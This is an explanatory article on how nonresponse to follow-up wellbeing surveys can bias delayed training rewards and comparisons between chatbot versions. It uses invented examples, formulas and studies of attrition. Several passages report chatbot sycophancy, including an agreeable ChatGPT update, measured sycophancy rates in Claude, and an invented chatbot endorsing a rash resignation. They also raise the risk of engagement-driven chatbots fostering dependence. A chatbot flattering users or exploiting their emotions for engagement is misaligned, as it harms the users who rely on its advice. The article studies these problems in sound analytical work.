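# How survey dropout biases long-term wellbeing rewards for conversational AI

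## From a follow-up survey to a training reward

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program whose billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how it replies. Developers first fit the parameters to a huge body of text. They then train the model further using scores for its replies, adjusting the parameters so that high-scoring kinds of reply become more common. The scores may come from users pressing a thumbs-up button, paid raters, or a second language model that checks replies against written rules.

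All of these judges see only the conversation. It may take weeks to become clear whether the chatbot's advice was worth following, and by then the user is the one who knows. A developer could therefore send users a questionnaire on their wellbeing weeks or months after their conversations (a follow-up survey) and turn the answers into a training score. Such a score is a delayed reward, because it arrives long after the behaviour being scored. But many people never answer, and the ones who do may be doing better than the ones who don't.

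### Why anyone would wait for the score

Instant ratings have been unreliable in conversations where wellbeing is at stake. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for what it calls disempowerment, and The Decoder reports that the affected users at first rated those conversations positively. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes a related problem with an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what was helpful. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it used feedback.

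Inferring a user's mood from the text of the chat isn't a much better way to measure long-term wellbeing. eWeek's *Emotional AI?* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of 131,484 emotionally driven conversations, in which users' language grew more positive as the conversation went on. Anthropic cautioned that the analysis measured short-term sentiment, not lasting wellbeing.

Some harms may not be traceable to any single conversation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group ended up less lonely (an estimated effect of −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference persisted two weeks after participants had gone back to using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). Most participants had been using AI for productivity (84.4%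 named it as their most frequent use) rather than to confide in it. Their open-ended answers suggest that, without the assistant, they asked other people for help. They might well have given a thumbs-up to each of the AI conversations they would otherwise have had. The p-values are close enough to 0.05 that the size of the effect is uncertain, but only a later measurement could detect an effect of this kind.

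Commercial incentives are another reason to want a score that tracks how people are doing. A developer that rewards a chatbot for time spent or subscriptions kept may end up with one that people struggle to stop using. Anthropic has written that it wants to avoid AIs that, through training or business incentives, exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue at the expense of wellbeing.

### One user, from conversation to update

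In March, Karin, an invented user, asks a chatbot whether she should resign from her job the next day without a plan. The chatbot tells her that this sounds like the right call. She likes the answer and resigns.

Over the next six weeks, she looks for work, argues with her sister and has the flu. She also talks to the chatbot another forty times, about covering letters and a broken boiler. In May the developer emails her an invitation to a short survey. If she answers, the survey software turns her replies into a score, say 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and attaches it to her March conversation or to all forty-one conversations. If she doesn't answer, the score is left blank.

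What happens next depends on two terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by scoring what it does. The policy is the chatbot's way of responding, as its trained parameters set it. More exactly, it is a rule that gives every possible reply a probability, given the conversation so far. The reward is the number that the training program tries to make large on average. Policy-gradient training connects them. The chatbot produces a reply by drawing from its probabilities, a reward comes back, and the program changes the parameters a little:

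$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(Y - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{reply} \mid \text{conversation})$$

$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $Y$ for the user's follow-up score. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that reply more probable. The baseline $b$ is a reference level, often a recent average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the average is 7 and Karin reports 3, then $Y - b = -4$, and the update makes "this sounds like the right call" less likely the next time somebody asks such a question. If she had reported 9, the update would have made it more likely. A single update is mostly noise, since the flu and the sister also affect the score. Over very many users the noise tends to cancel, and the policy drifts towards replies that people with good scores received.

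When the field is empty, there is no $Y$, and the program cannot compute the line. An engineer must have decided beforehand whether to skip Karin's conversation or replace the missing score with a number $c$, called the fill value.

### Reward or yardstick

A developer can also use the same survey to choose between finished models, instead of feeding Karin's score into an update. This use places quite different demands on the survey. The developer could randomly assign users to one of two versions of the chatbot, survey everyone after six weeks, and release the version with the higher average score.

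Using the score to reward single conversations requires judging a particular reply, which is hard to do from one number covering six weeks and forty-one conversations. The score also arrives late, since by May the developer may have replaced the policy that answered Karin in March. Using the score as a yardstick to compare versions of the chatbot avoids most of these problems. Random assignment spreads outside influences, such as sisters and flu, evenly over the versions, so any remaining gap in the true averages, chance aside, comes from the chatbot, and nobody needs to know which reply did the damage. Choosing among versions still shapes the policy that users end up with, but in larger and rarer steps than training does. This comparison depends on who answers the survey just as heavily as the reward does.

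### What developers have said they do

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly that it trains a chatbot on wellbeing reported weeks later, or that it uses such reports to choose between model versions. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because both companies publish only part of their training methods, and it is no evidence about other developers.

The training that Anthropic and OpenAI do describe relies on judgements of behaviour. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that an automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic identified how users in those conversations pushed back and wrote synthetic scenarios using the same patterns. In training, Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and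 a separate instance of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave. The next model, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor in relationship guidance, though Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new data. The reward comes from a grader reading a synthetic conversation, so it doesn't measure how any user's life went afterwards. An OpenAI post on sensitive conversations describes mental health experts helping to teach the model to recognise distress and point people towards professional care, which also relies on expert judgement of what a good response looks like.

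Evaluation follows the same pattern. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that more than 80 licensed experts helped shape a new OpenAI benchmark. It also reports OpenAI's own figures, in which newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Outside the companies, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, compared ten models over 48,540 simulated conversations, using a language model as judge. Simulated users have the advantage that they don't drop out, but they can't report months later that they regret a conversation.

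OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and says it is improving how it measures real-world usefulness over the long term. The post doesn't specify those measures or connect them to training. Unlike survey responses, return data is available for every account, because a person who has left counts as not returning. But return is a poor substitute for wellbeing, because users who have become dependent on the chatbot also return.

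Both companies have also measured wellbeing over weeks or months for research. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* covers a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks while researchers varied features such as the model's personality and whether it spoke or wrote. The outcomes included loneliness and emotional dependence. This is very nearly the yardstick design. The researchers hope such work can guide platform development, but they don't report using the results to choose a model. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) comes closest to the survey half of Karin's story. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, asking about life satisfaction, capabilities,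 self-knowledge and relationships. It also had usage data from participants' accounts, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language press report *Anthropic*.

The follow-up survey and the methods for training on scores both exist, but combining them is only a proposal, and Anthropic's announced plans don't go that far. In its April post on guidance, Anthropic called following up with people after they had received advice "a promising approach" to learning about real-world outcomes. After the September survey, it was testing whether a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want to interact with it makes their use more intentional. Diario TI also lists a study of young people and a pilot to give outside researchers access to usage data. Judging a product change by what users later report is a step towards judging it by their later wellbeing, though this test looks at intentional use instead.

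### Where an answer gets lost

Karin's answer can be lost at several points between the March conversation and the May score. She may have deleted her account, in which case the developer may have no address for her or no right to use it. She may have turned notifications off, or she may receive the invitation and not read it. She may open the survey and give up at the ninth question, though the developer still has her score if the life-satisfaction question came before that. She may be too ill to answer. She may also have died, in which case no May score exists, even in principle, and the developer has to decide how a death should count because no statistical method can settle that.

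Attrition is survey researchers' term for the loss of people from later survey waves, for whatever reason. Churn is a business term for when people stop using a product. The two often go together, but one can happen without the other. Diario TI reports that 28% of participants completed Anthropic's follow-up, and that people who had cut their use of Claude dropped out more often. Still, someone who has left the chatbot may answer an emailed survey, and a daily user may ignore every survey. If the developer sends the survey only through the app, everyone who stops using the app is also lost to the survey.

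Differential attrition, where the rate of dropout or the mix of people who drop out differs between models, can bias a comparison of those models. If the rate and mix were the same for every model, attrition would do little harm to the comparison.

### Three ways for a score to be missing

How much harm a missing survey response does depends on why it is missing. Let $O$ be 1 if the developer observes a user's score $Y$ and 0 if not, let $p$ be the probability of observing it, and let $X$ be everything on record about the user: age, subscription, usage, conversations, and earlier survey answers.

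Scores are missing completely at random when $p$ is the same for everyone, whatever their $X$ or $Y$. This happens if, to save money, the developer invites one user in five at random and everyone invited answers. The respondents are then a random sample of all users, so their average score differs from the average for all users only by chance.

Scores are missing at random when, among people with the same recorded data, the chance of answering does not depend on the unseen score. The name is misleading because $p$, the probability of answering, can still vary a great deal between groups. Suppose students answer half as often as pensioners, but among students with the same record, unhappy ones are as likely to reply as happy ones. A plain average then counts too many pensioners, but the developer knows everyone's age and can correct for it.

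Scores are missing not at random when, even among people who are alike in everything the developer recorded, whether someone answers depends on the score they would have given. For example, another user might have the same age, subscription and usage as Karin, and have asked the same question and got the same reply. He found a better job and fills in the survey, while Karin is broke and embarrassed and deletes the email. The developer's records for the two differ only in whether they answered.

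Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a plainer example from film recommendation in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. If people rate only the films they enjoy, comedy and horror may both have only five-star ratings, and a recommender using those ratings would treat the genres as equally popular. They study how to estimate how good a policy is from logged data when people drop out and do not return. They prove that standard estimators, which take the recorded history into account, remain valid when scores are missing at random and can be biased when they are not. They also point out that the observed data alone cannot establish whether scores are missing at random. Establishing that would require the missing scores themselves, so the judgment has to rest on knowledge of the setting.

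The answer can differ between two analysts of the same survey. Suppose Karin told the chatbot in April that she regretted resigning. A developer that includes this in $X$ accounts for part of the reason she stopped answering the survey, but an outside researcher who has only the questionnaires does not.

### Whose average

A developer should want the mean score of everyone who used the model, $E[Y]$, including people who tried it for a day and left. Wang and colleagues ask the equivalent question in their setting, which is what the policy's value would be if no data had gone missing. The survey instead gives the respondent mean, $J = E[Y \mid O = 1]$, which is the average score among those who answered.

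Suppose models A and B have 1,000 users each, and after six weeks every user is at either 8 or 3 on the ten-point scale. Under model A, 800 users are at 8 and 200 are at 3, so the mean over all users is 7.0. Under model B, 600 are at 8 and 400 are at 3, so the mean is 6.0. A developer with all 2,000 scores would release A. In practice, the developer has scores only from the users who answered the survey, so each model's respondent mean depends on how many of A's 200 and B's 400 unhappy users answered.

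## Who stops answering, and how they fared

The error in a respondent mean is the share of people who didn't answer, multiplied by the gap in average score between those who answered and those who didn't:

$$J - E[Y] = P(O=0)\,\bigl(J - E[Y \mid O=0]\bigr)$$

If 70% of users don't answer a survey and their average wellbeing score is one point below the respondents' average, the respondents' average is 0.7 points higher than the average for all users. Researchers who follow chatbot users over time can count the people who stop answering but can seldom find out how they were doing, so the best evidence on this difference comes from psychotherapy and from mental health surveys during the pandemic.

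### Anthropic's follow-up of Claude users

Only 28% of the 2,192 people in Anthropic's wellbeing study answered the September survey, so each of the 624 who did represents about three and a half of the original participants. Most didn't answer even though Anthropic paid the participants, who in March had filled in a questionnaire and been interviewed by a specialized version of Claude, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες*.

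The 28% excludes users who left before the first questionnaire. Diario TI reports that the participants were active users who had volunteered, and that heavy users and paying subscribers were overrepresented. Someone who took bad advice from Claude in January and closed their account in February could not have taken part.

People who had cut their use of Claude dropped out at a higher rate, though Diario TI gives no figure. This biases a wellbeing average only if cutting back is associated with feeling better or worse. The study offers some evidence that the link is weak. Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) reports that in March, time spent on Claude.ai, active days and number of conversations had no clear correlation with the four wellbeing measures. The heaviest 5% and 1% of users did not score significantly lower either, though those groups were small. Dropout by September doesn't affect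 these results because they come from the March answers.

But the March results compare heavy users with light ones, and people whose use had fallen dropped out more often. Huxiu reports that changes in use over the six months were also mostly unrelated to changes in wellbeing, but a change in wellbeing can only be calculated for someone who answered twice. Among people who cut back, those who still answered may have finished a project, while those who didn't may have been fed up with Claude. The data from the 624 cannot rule this out.

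Dropout may inflate the study's measure of how capable people feel. HuffPost Greece reports that people who increased their use of Claude.ai felt slightly more capable in September than in March. If people who cut back felt less capable, including those who left the study, then the September respondents felt more capable on average than the whole group did. The evidence for this is weak, since A News reports that the association was not statistically significant under the study's broadest correction.

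Capabilities was also the only one of the four measures to change significantly among the 624, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Each person's September score is compared with their own March score, so the fall can't be the result of confident people leaving the sample. It may still be a poor guide to what happened to the other 1,568. If, hypothetically, their scores fell by 0.20 instead of 0.09, the fall for all 2,192 would be about 0.17, nearly twice the published one. The overall fall could equally be smaller than 0.09 if the people who didn't respond did better than those who did. With 72% of the scores missing, the range of possible results is very wide without assumptions about the missing scores.

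The capabilities score of participants aged 18 to 24 fell by 0.27, three times the overall decline, and HuffPost Greece reports that younger participants scored lower on every wellbeing measure. If young adults were also more likely to drop out, the overall figure understates the decline. Anthropic knows its participants' ages, so it could correct for the part of the bias that comes from age.

Some users in the study did tell Anthropic about bad experiences. Huxiu reports that 13% of the 535 people interviewed about their capabilities felt that their abilities had weakened or they had come to depend on AI. Of the 578 interviewed about their relationships, 5% said that using AI had brought friction or distance, and 7% had begun turning to AI instead of other people for help. It is harder to know whether unhappy users report their experiences in proportion to their numbers.

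### Why trials keep people whom a product survey would lose

Randomised trials of chatbots usually keep far more of their participants, partly because of how researchers run them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants filled in surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21, and gave recorded interviews on the first and last days. The researchers also monitored whether people did their task each day. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships.

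In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had people in a British sample of 2,302 talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes about health, careers or relationships. Two to three weeks later, they asked them what they had done and how they were. The study kept about 95% of its participants. By contrast, a trial of a chatbot for people getting over a breakup lost 32.7% of its participants in seven days. Dropout rates were similar in both arms, but different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each.

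The breakup trial lost about six times as large a share of its participants as the advice trial in less than half the time, so the length of the wait can't fully explain the dropout. People in the middle of a breakup may have less patience for questionnaires, and having to keep using a chatbot takes more effort than having a single conversation. Typical losses fall between those of the two trials, according to an earlier review, *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*. Jabir and colleagues (2024) pooled randomised trials of mental health chatbots and found that roughly a fifth of participants dropped out of the shorter trials and somewhat more out of the longer ones.

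These differences greatly affect how large the error could be. Suppose participants who don't answer score half a point below those who do. The respondent mean would then be too high by a negligible 0.025 points if 95% of people answered, but by 0.36 points if 28% did.

A developer that surveys its own users shouldn't expect to retain as many of them as a trial like the Replika study does. Guingrich and Graziano recruited its participants through Prolific, an online marketplace where people take part in research for money. They accepted only people with a Prolific approval rate of at least 95%, which favours people who finish what they start. They paid $20 an hour, for a total of $110 to anyone who completed the whole study. Participants also had a daily task, so they never went three weeks without contact.

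Karin has none of these reasons to answer. Her invitation arrives two months after the conversation, from the company whose chatbot told her to resign, and she loses nothing by ignoring it. The Prolific participants had a reason to fill in the next survey even if they disliked Replika, because the researchers didn't contact them through the chatbot. In a study of AI companions, 108 people who had given up the chatbot altogether still answered the later questions, which they would not have seen if the survey had appeared only inside the app.

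A trial also keeps people using the product, because someone who would normally have abandoned Replika after two days has a financial reason to keep talking to it for twenty-one. This helps researchers estimate the effects of three weeks of use, but it suppresses the churn that affects product surveys. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, ordinary churn could begin only when the daily task ended. They contacted participants again four weeks later to see who was still using the chatbot or playing the word games.

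Sometimes the assigned task gives people a reason to drop out. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the participants most likely to give up on the fourteen-day ban on AI assistants were presumably those who found it hardest, and the one-day group faced no comparable strain. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but they will differ by the end if the harder assignment drives away a particular kind of participant.

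### Two cases where researchers learned more about the silent

English mental health services provide some of the best evidence on the gap. They had often measured their results by giving patients a questionnaire at the start of treatment and another at the end, so patients who stopped coming never completed the second one. Before the national expansion of talking therapies under a programme called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT), two pilot services in Doncaster and Newham instead asked patients to complete short questionnaires on depression and anxiety at every session. When someone stopped coming, the service still had the score from their last appointment.

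*Improving access to psychological therapy* (Clark, Layard and colleagues, 2009) evaluated pilot services that recorded patients' scores session by session and also gave them a conventional questionnaire at the beginning and end of treatment. Many patients never completed the final questionnaire, and their session scores showed that they had improved less than those who did. A service relying only on the final questionnaire would have overestimated how much it was helping patients.

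Even this method doesn't completely fill in the missing score. It shows how patients were at their last appointment, but someone who left after the third session may have recovered the following month or got much worse. Still, it measures people close to when they left, which a survey with a six-month gap can't do.

The second case is a survey, so it is closer to the chatbot problem. Early in the pandemic, a large British study found that symptoms of anxiety and depression declined after an initial peak, while American data from fresh samples showed that they stayed high. The British analysis had excluded nearly 40% of respondents because they hadn't completed enough follow-up surveys. Czeisler, Wiley and colleagues (2021) suspected that the decline partly reflected who remained. In *Uncovering survivorship bias in longitudinal mental health surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic*, they looked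 for the same pattern among 4,039 Americans who answered a survey in April 2020 and were then invited to take more.

People who answered only the first of the four surveys, in April, were already doing worse at that point than people who answered all four. After adjustment for demographic differences, symptoms of depression were 1.43 times as common in the first group, and symptoms of anxiety were 1.30 times as common.

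Czeisler and colleagues then looked at people who had newly developed symptoms. Their odds of not completing follow-up surveys were 1.68 times as high for new anxiety and 1.56 times as high for new depression. If 30 in 100 of the other participants left, an odds ratio of 1.68 would mean that about 42 in 100 of the newly anxious did. This result is more troubling for a delayed reward than the first one. A developer that has low scores from March can correct for them, but the reward is supposed to measure what changed after the conversation, and people whose condition had worsened were more likely to stop answering.

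Czeisler and colleagues could only use answers that people gave before they stopped responding, so these findings don't prove that the scores were missing not at random. Those earlier answers might account for the whole relation between silence and the unseen scores, in which case an analyst who had them could remove the bias. The study does show that adjusting only for demographics such as age, sex and income would still have left a developer with too many healthy people in its average.

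### People who leave because they are better

People may also stop answering because they no longer need help. In *Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration*, Barkham, Connell and colleagues (2006) found that British therapy clients who attended fewer sessions were more likely to have recovered. People probably stop when they feel well enough, so those who improve quickly stop early. But all of these clients had agreed the ending with their therapist, so they are a poor guide to people who disappear without notice. In the IAPT pilots, patients with no final questionnaire had improved less than those who completed one.

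Chatbot users don't arrange with anyone when they will stop. A man who talked to a chatbot every night after his divorce may stop because he has started seeing friends again, and may then delete a survey about a period he would rather forget. In the usage data, he looks like someone who left in disgust. The deactivation experiment gives this possibility some support, because people who went without AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time socialising. If people who cut back by choice benefit in the same way, some of those missing from Anthropic's September survey were less lonely than those who answered. The comparison is loose, since Zhao and colleagues told people to stop using all AI assistants, while someone who cuts back on Claude may just have moved to ChatGPT.

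Some unhappy users also stay. A News reports that people who felt resigned to using AI tended to have lower wellbeing, and one of them, quoted by HuffPost Greece, missed writing code but saw no way back. A programmer in that position keeps opening Claude every working day and remains easy to survey. Habit can also keep unhappy people using AI. In March, 38% of participants said that they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need. Huxiu reports that people who used AI more deliberately scored higher on all four wellbeing measures, with correlations from 0.17 for life satisfaction to 0.36 for self-knowledge. Anthropic suggests that people who feel disconnected from others may open the chatbot by reflex when they could have asked a friend. Such people would be overrepresented in any survey that reached users through the app.

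### How far the direction is known

In general mental health surveys, it is reasonable to expect people who stop answering to be doing worse than those who continue. The pandemic survey and the therapy pilots both suggest this, and a plausible explanation is that depression makes small chores harder. The differences are moderate. At a ratio of 1.43, many depressed people still kept answering and many healthy people stopped.

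This expectation is weaker for chatbots. Anthropic's usage data show that some participants who stopped answering had cut back on Claude, but the data don't measure how those people felt. The direction of the bias may also depend on what the survey measures. The September respondents probably felt a little more capable than the people who left, given the weak association between feeling capable and use, but the deactivation experiment suggests they may also have been lonelier. A single wellbeing score that combined the two could be too high or too low.

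The direction of the bias might even differ between two models. Suppose one chatbot solves people's problems quickly, so its contented users leave and forget about it, while another makes people dependent and keeps its unhappy users within reach of the survey. The first chatbot's respondent mean would be too low. The second's would also be too low if its contented users drifted away, but too high if its worst-affected users closed their accounts in anger. Knowing that people who stop answering generally tend to be worse off wouldn't tell a developer which of these had happened.

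## How missing answers can reverse a comparison between two models

If dropout makes both models' respondent means 0.7 points too high, the better model still has the higher mean. The order can reverse only if dropout shifts the two means by different amounts.

### What sets the size of the error

Let $p$ be a user's own chance of answering, given everything about them, including the score they would report. The respondent mean then weights every user's score by that user's $p$:

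$$J = E[Y \mid O=1] = \frac{E[OY]}{P(O=1)} = \frac{E[pY]}{E[p]}$$

Someone with a 50% chance of answering counts five times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Subtracting the true mean gives the error:

$$J - E[Y] = \frac{E[pY] - E[p]\,E[Y]}{E[p]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p, Y)}{E[p]}$$

The numerator is the covariance between answering and the score, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. It is positive if users who fare well are more likely to answer, and zero if the two have no linear relation. The denominator is the response rate, so the same covariance produces a larger bias when fewer people answer.

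Tourangeau, in *Science and survey management*, uses an approximate form of this formula, citing Bethlehem (1988). He splits the covariance into how much people's chances of answering vary, how much their scores vary, and the correlation between the two. *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) gives a version that is exact for any finite group and uses a record of who actually answered instead of each person's chance of answering.

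When people at both ends of the scale skip a survey, the resulting biases can partly cancel out. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs with Rewards Missing Not at Random*, point out that patients with worsening symptoms tend to skip quality-of-life questionnaires, while patients who feel well may skip them too. If both groups skip them at similar rates, the covariance between answering and the score may be close to zero even though answering depends strongly on the score.

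### The worse model comes out ahead

The true averages of the invented models A and B were one point apart earlier, but from here on the gap is smaller. Each model has 1,000 users, who either fare well and would report a 7 or come to harm and would report a 3. Under each model, half of the users who fare well answer the survey. Among harmed users, 40% answer under A but only 10% under B, perhaps because B's harmed users are angrier and close their accounts.

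| Invented example | Well users who answer | Harmed users who answer | True mean | Respondent mean | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 0.13 |
| Model B | 350 of 700 | 30 of 300 | 5.80 | 6.68 | 0.88 |

A is actually 0.40 points better than B, but B scores 0.35 points higher in the survey. B harms 100 more people than A, but its survey results include 50 fewer harmed people. Dividing the covariance by the response rate, as in the formula, gives the same errors: 0.064 / 0.48 ≈ 0.13 for A and 0.336 / 0.38 ≈ 0.88 for B.

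An ordinary significance test wouldn't reveal the error. B's lead is about four times its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in such a gap, so the developer would see strong evidence for the wrong model. With ten times as many users, the lead would stay about the same but the standard error would shrink by about two thirds, making the developer even more confident in the wrong model.

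The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how little a large sample helps. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) restates his result, which writes the error as a product of three factors:

$$J - E[Y] = \rho_{Y,O} \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma_Y$$

$N$ is the number of users, $n$ the number who answered, $\sigma_Y$ the standard deviation of the scores, and $\rho_{Y,O}$ the correlation between the score and having answered. In the invented example, that correlation is 0.08 for A and 0.38 for B. Meng converts the error into an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would miss the true mean by as much. B's 380 respondents estimate the mean about as accurately as four randomly chosen users who all answer. The developer can't calculate the correlation or the effective sample size from the survey, because both depend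 on the scores of people who didn't answer.

At very low response rates, even a tiny correlation between wellbeing and responding matters. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes a survey inside an online product that about 0.6% of people answered. Response rates and answers both differed between groups of users. If A had that response rate, a correlation of only 0.02 would raise its respondent mean by 0.41 points, more than the true difference between A and B. In that case, 0.68% of well users and 0.29% of harmed users would answer, and a developer would have trouble seeing why a gap of 0.4 percentage points matters.

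### Equal response rates prove nothing

In the example, 48% of A's users and 38% of B's users answer, so a careful analyst might notice the difference and distrust the result. Suppose the developer then sends B's users more reminders inside the app. B's 700 well users still open the app, and the number who answer rises from 350 to 450. Its harmed users have left, so the number of answers from them stays at 30. Both models now have 480 respondents, so the analyst no longer sees a difference in response rates, but B's respondent mean has risen from 6.68 to 6.75, further above the mean for all its users.

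The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may make some estimates more biased. Tourangeau describes one way this can happen. The final phase of a large American family survey focused on areas with many people who had not yet answered, especially people the researchers expected to respond. He notes that this might bring in more respondents like those who had already answered.

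Response rates are a poor guide to error in practice too. Brick and Tourangeau reanalysed 955 estimates of nonresponse bias from earlier studies, comparing each result from respondents with the result for the full sample. Higher response rates went with smaller relative errors, but only weakly, with a correlation of −0.19. The correlation strengthened to about −0.4 when they averaged the errors within each study and gave more weight to studies with more estimates. Errors also varied between questions in the same survey, so a comparison of A and B could be right for life satisfaction but wrong for loneliness.

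To see how equal rates can hide a reversal, it helps to ask what each person would do under either model. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, sort people into those who would answer whichever treatment they received, those who would answer under only one of the two, and those who would never answer. Imagine the same 1,000 invented users under A and under B, with B harming the 200 people whom A harms and 100 more. If the people who answer under the two models overlap as much as the numbers allow, the groups look like this:

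| Invented users who would answer | Number | True mean under A | True mean under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under either model | 380 | 6.79 | 6.68 |
| Only under A | 100 | 4.60 | 3.00 |
| Only under B | 100 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Under neither | 420 | 5.86 | 5.38 |

Model A does at least as well as model B in every row. But the mean for A's respondents includes the second group, most of whom are doing badly, while the mean for B's respondents includes the third group, all of whom are doing well. The response rates match only because these two groups happen to be the same size.

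Ghanem and colleagues prove that equal response rates make a comparison of respondents fair only under a further assumption. Either everyone who would answer under one treatment would also answer under the other, or the people who would answer only under one are like those who would answer only under the other. In their school example, a remedial maths programme keeps weak pupils who would otherwise have left, but it also leads to larger classes, so some parents of strong pupils move them to private schools. If researchers can follow only the pupils who remain, the same number could leave with and without the programme, even though very different pupils remain in each case.

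Unequal response rates don't necessarily bias the comparison. If a developer's survey emails failed to reach a random tenth of model B's users, B would have fewer respondents but the same expected mean.

### Why randomisation doesn't protect the comparison

Random assignment makes A's and B's users alike at the start, but not necessarily the ones who answer. A causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, shows why:

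$$\text{model} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow O, \qquad \text{model} \rightarrow O, \qquad U \rightarrow Y, \qquad U \rightarrow O$$

$U$ stands for everything else about the user, such as their health, temperament and savings. The model affects the score $Y$, and the score affects $O$, whether the user answers. The model may also affect answering directly, for instance by keeping people in the app, where they will see the survey. Users are assigned to models at random, so no arrow runs from $U$ to the model, and the two are unrelated among all users.

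But both the model and $U$ affect $O$, so looking only at people with $O = 1$ creates a relation between the model and $U$. Suppose 300 of each model's users were fragile at the start, meaning that they already had low wellbeing or little to fall back on. B harms all 300, while A harms 200 and leaves the other 100 well. With 480 respondents each, A's respondents include 130 fragile people (80 harmed and 50 well) and B's include only 30. Fragile users made up 30% of both groups at assignment, but they make up 27% of A's respondents and 6% of B's. The developer is therefore comparing a less fragile group of B's users with a group of A's users that is closer to the original mix.

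Removing the direct arrow from the model to $O$ would not solve the problem, because the model would still affect answering through the score. Wei and colleagues draw a similar diagram for a sequence of decisions, with an arrow from the reward to whether it is recorded.

In intensive care, data can go missing without patients choosing to withhold it. Wang and colleagues explain that sepsis patients' records stop when they die, and that those who died had higher scores for organ failure. An analysis that ignores this can underestimate how much a treatment lowers the score, partly because a treatment that keeps the sickest patients alive also keeps their high scores in its average.

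### When the errors cancel

The errors cancel most cleanly if the choice of model has no influence on who answers. Some people dislike surveys and others enjoy them, but each person would have the same $p$ under A as under B. Writing $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ for a person's score under each model, the difference between the respondent means is then

$$J_A - J_B = E[Y_A - Y_B] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,\; Y_A - Y_B)}{E[p]}$$

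If unhappy people are equally unlikely to answer under either model, their missing answers bias the comparison only if the benefit of A over B differs between people who tend to answer and people who don't. Ghanem and colleagues use job training as an example. If educated people gain more from the training and also answer more surveys, the average benefit is larger among respondents than in the whole group. The result is still true for the respondents, and the developer can decide whether that is good enough to act on.

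Missing answers can distort the comparison even when the chance of answering depends on the score in the same way for both models. Suppose that under both models 50% of well users answer and 10% of harmed users do. In this invented example, the respondent means are 6.81 for A and 6.68 for B. A still correctly ranks above B, but the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13 because B has more harmed users, most of whom don't answer.

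When people with higher wellbeing scores are more likely to answer, and scores vary more among one model's users than the other's, missing answers can reverse the models' order. Suppose all of A's users are at 6, while half of B's are at 8 and half are at 3. The true means are 6.0 for A and 5.5 for B. If people at 8 answer 50% of the time and people at 3 answer 10% of the time, the mean among B's respondents is 7.17. A's remains 6.0 whatever its response rate. A survey with this response pattern favours a model that helps some people greatly and harms others over one that leaves everybody moderately well.

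### What a baseline survey can reveal

A developer can check for some of these problems by surveying people before assigning them to a model. If the original 300 fragile users had reported low wellbeing in that survey, the developer would clearly see that they made up 27% of later respondents for A and 6% for B. The developer would also see the imbalance among people who didn't answer, where the fragile share would be 33% for A and 52% for B.

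Ghanem and colleagues build two tests on this idea. The first tests whether the comparison is fair for the people who answered. An analyst checks that baseline scores match between A's and B's respondents, and between A's and B's non-respondents. The second tests whether the comparison also holds for everyone in the experiment, which requires baseline scores to match across all four groups.

Tests for dropout bias have been applied to Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families on condition that their children attended school. Researchers assigned 320 localities to the programme and 186 to a comparison group, then lost track of about 18% of the children across the follow-up surveys. Before the programme, about 87% of the children who later stayed in the data were enrolled in school, compared with 61% of those who disappeared. Within each of these two categories, enrolment was nearly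 the same in the programme and comparison groups. The estimated effect, a 4.6 percentage point rise in enrolment, therefore passes the test for the children who stayed in the data but fails it for the full group.

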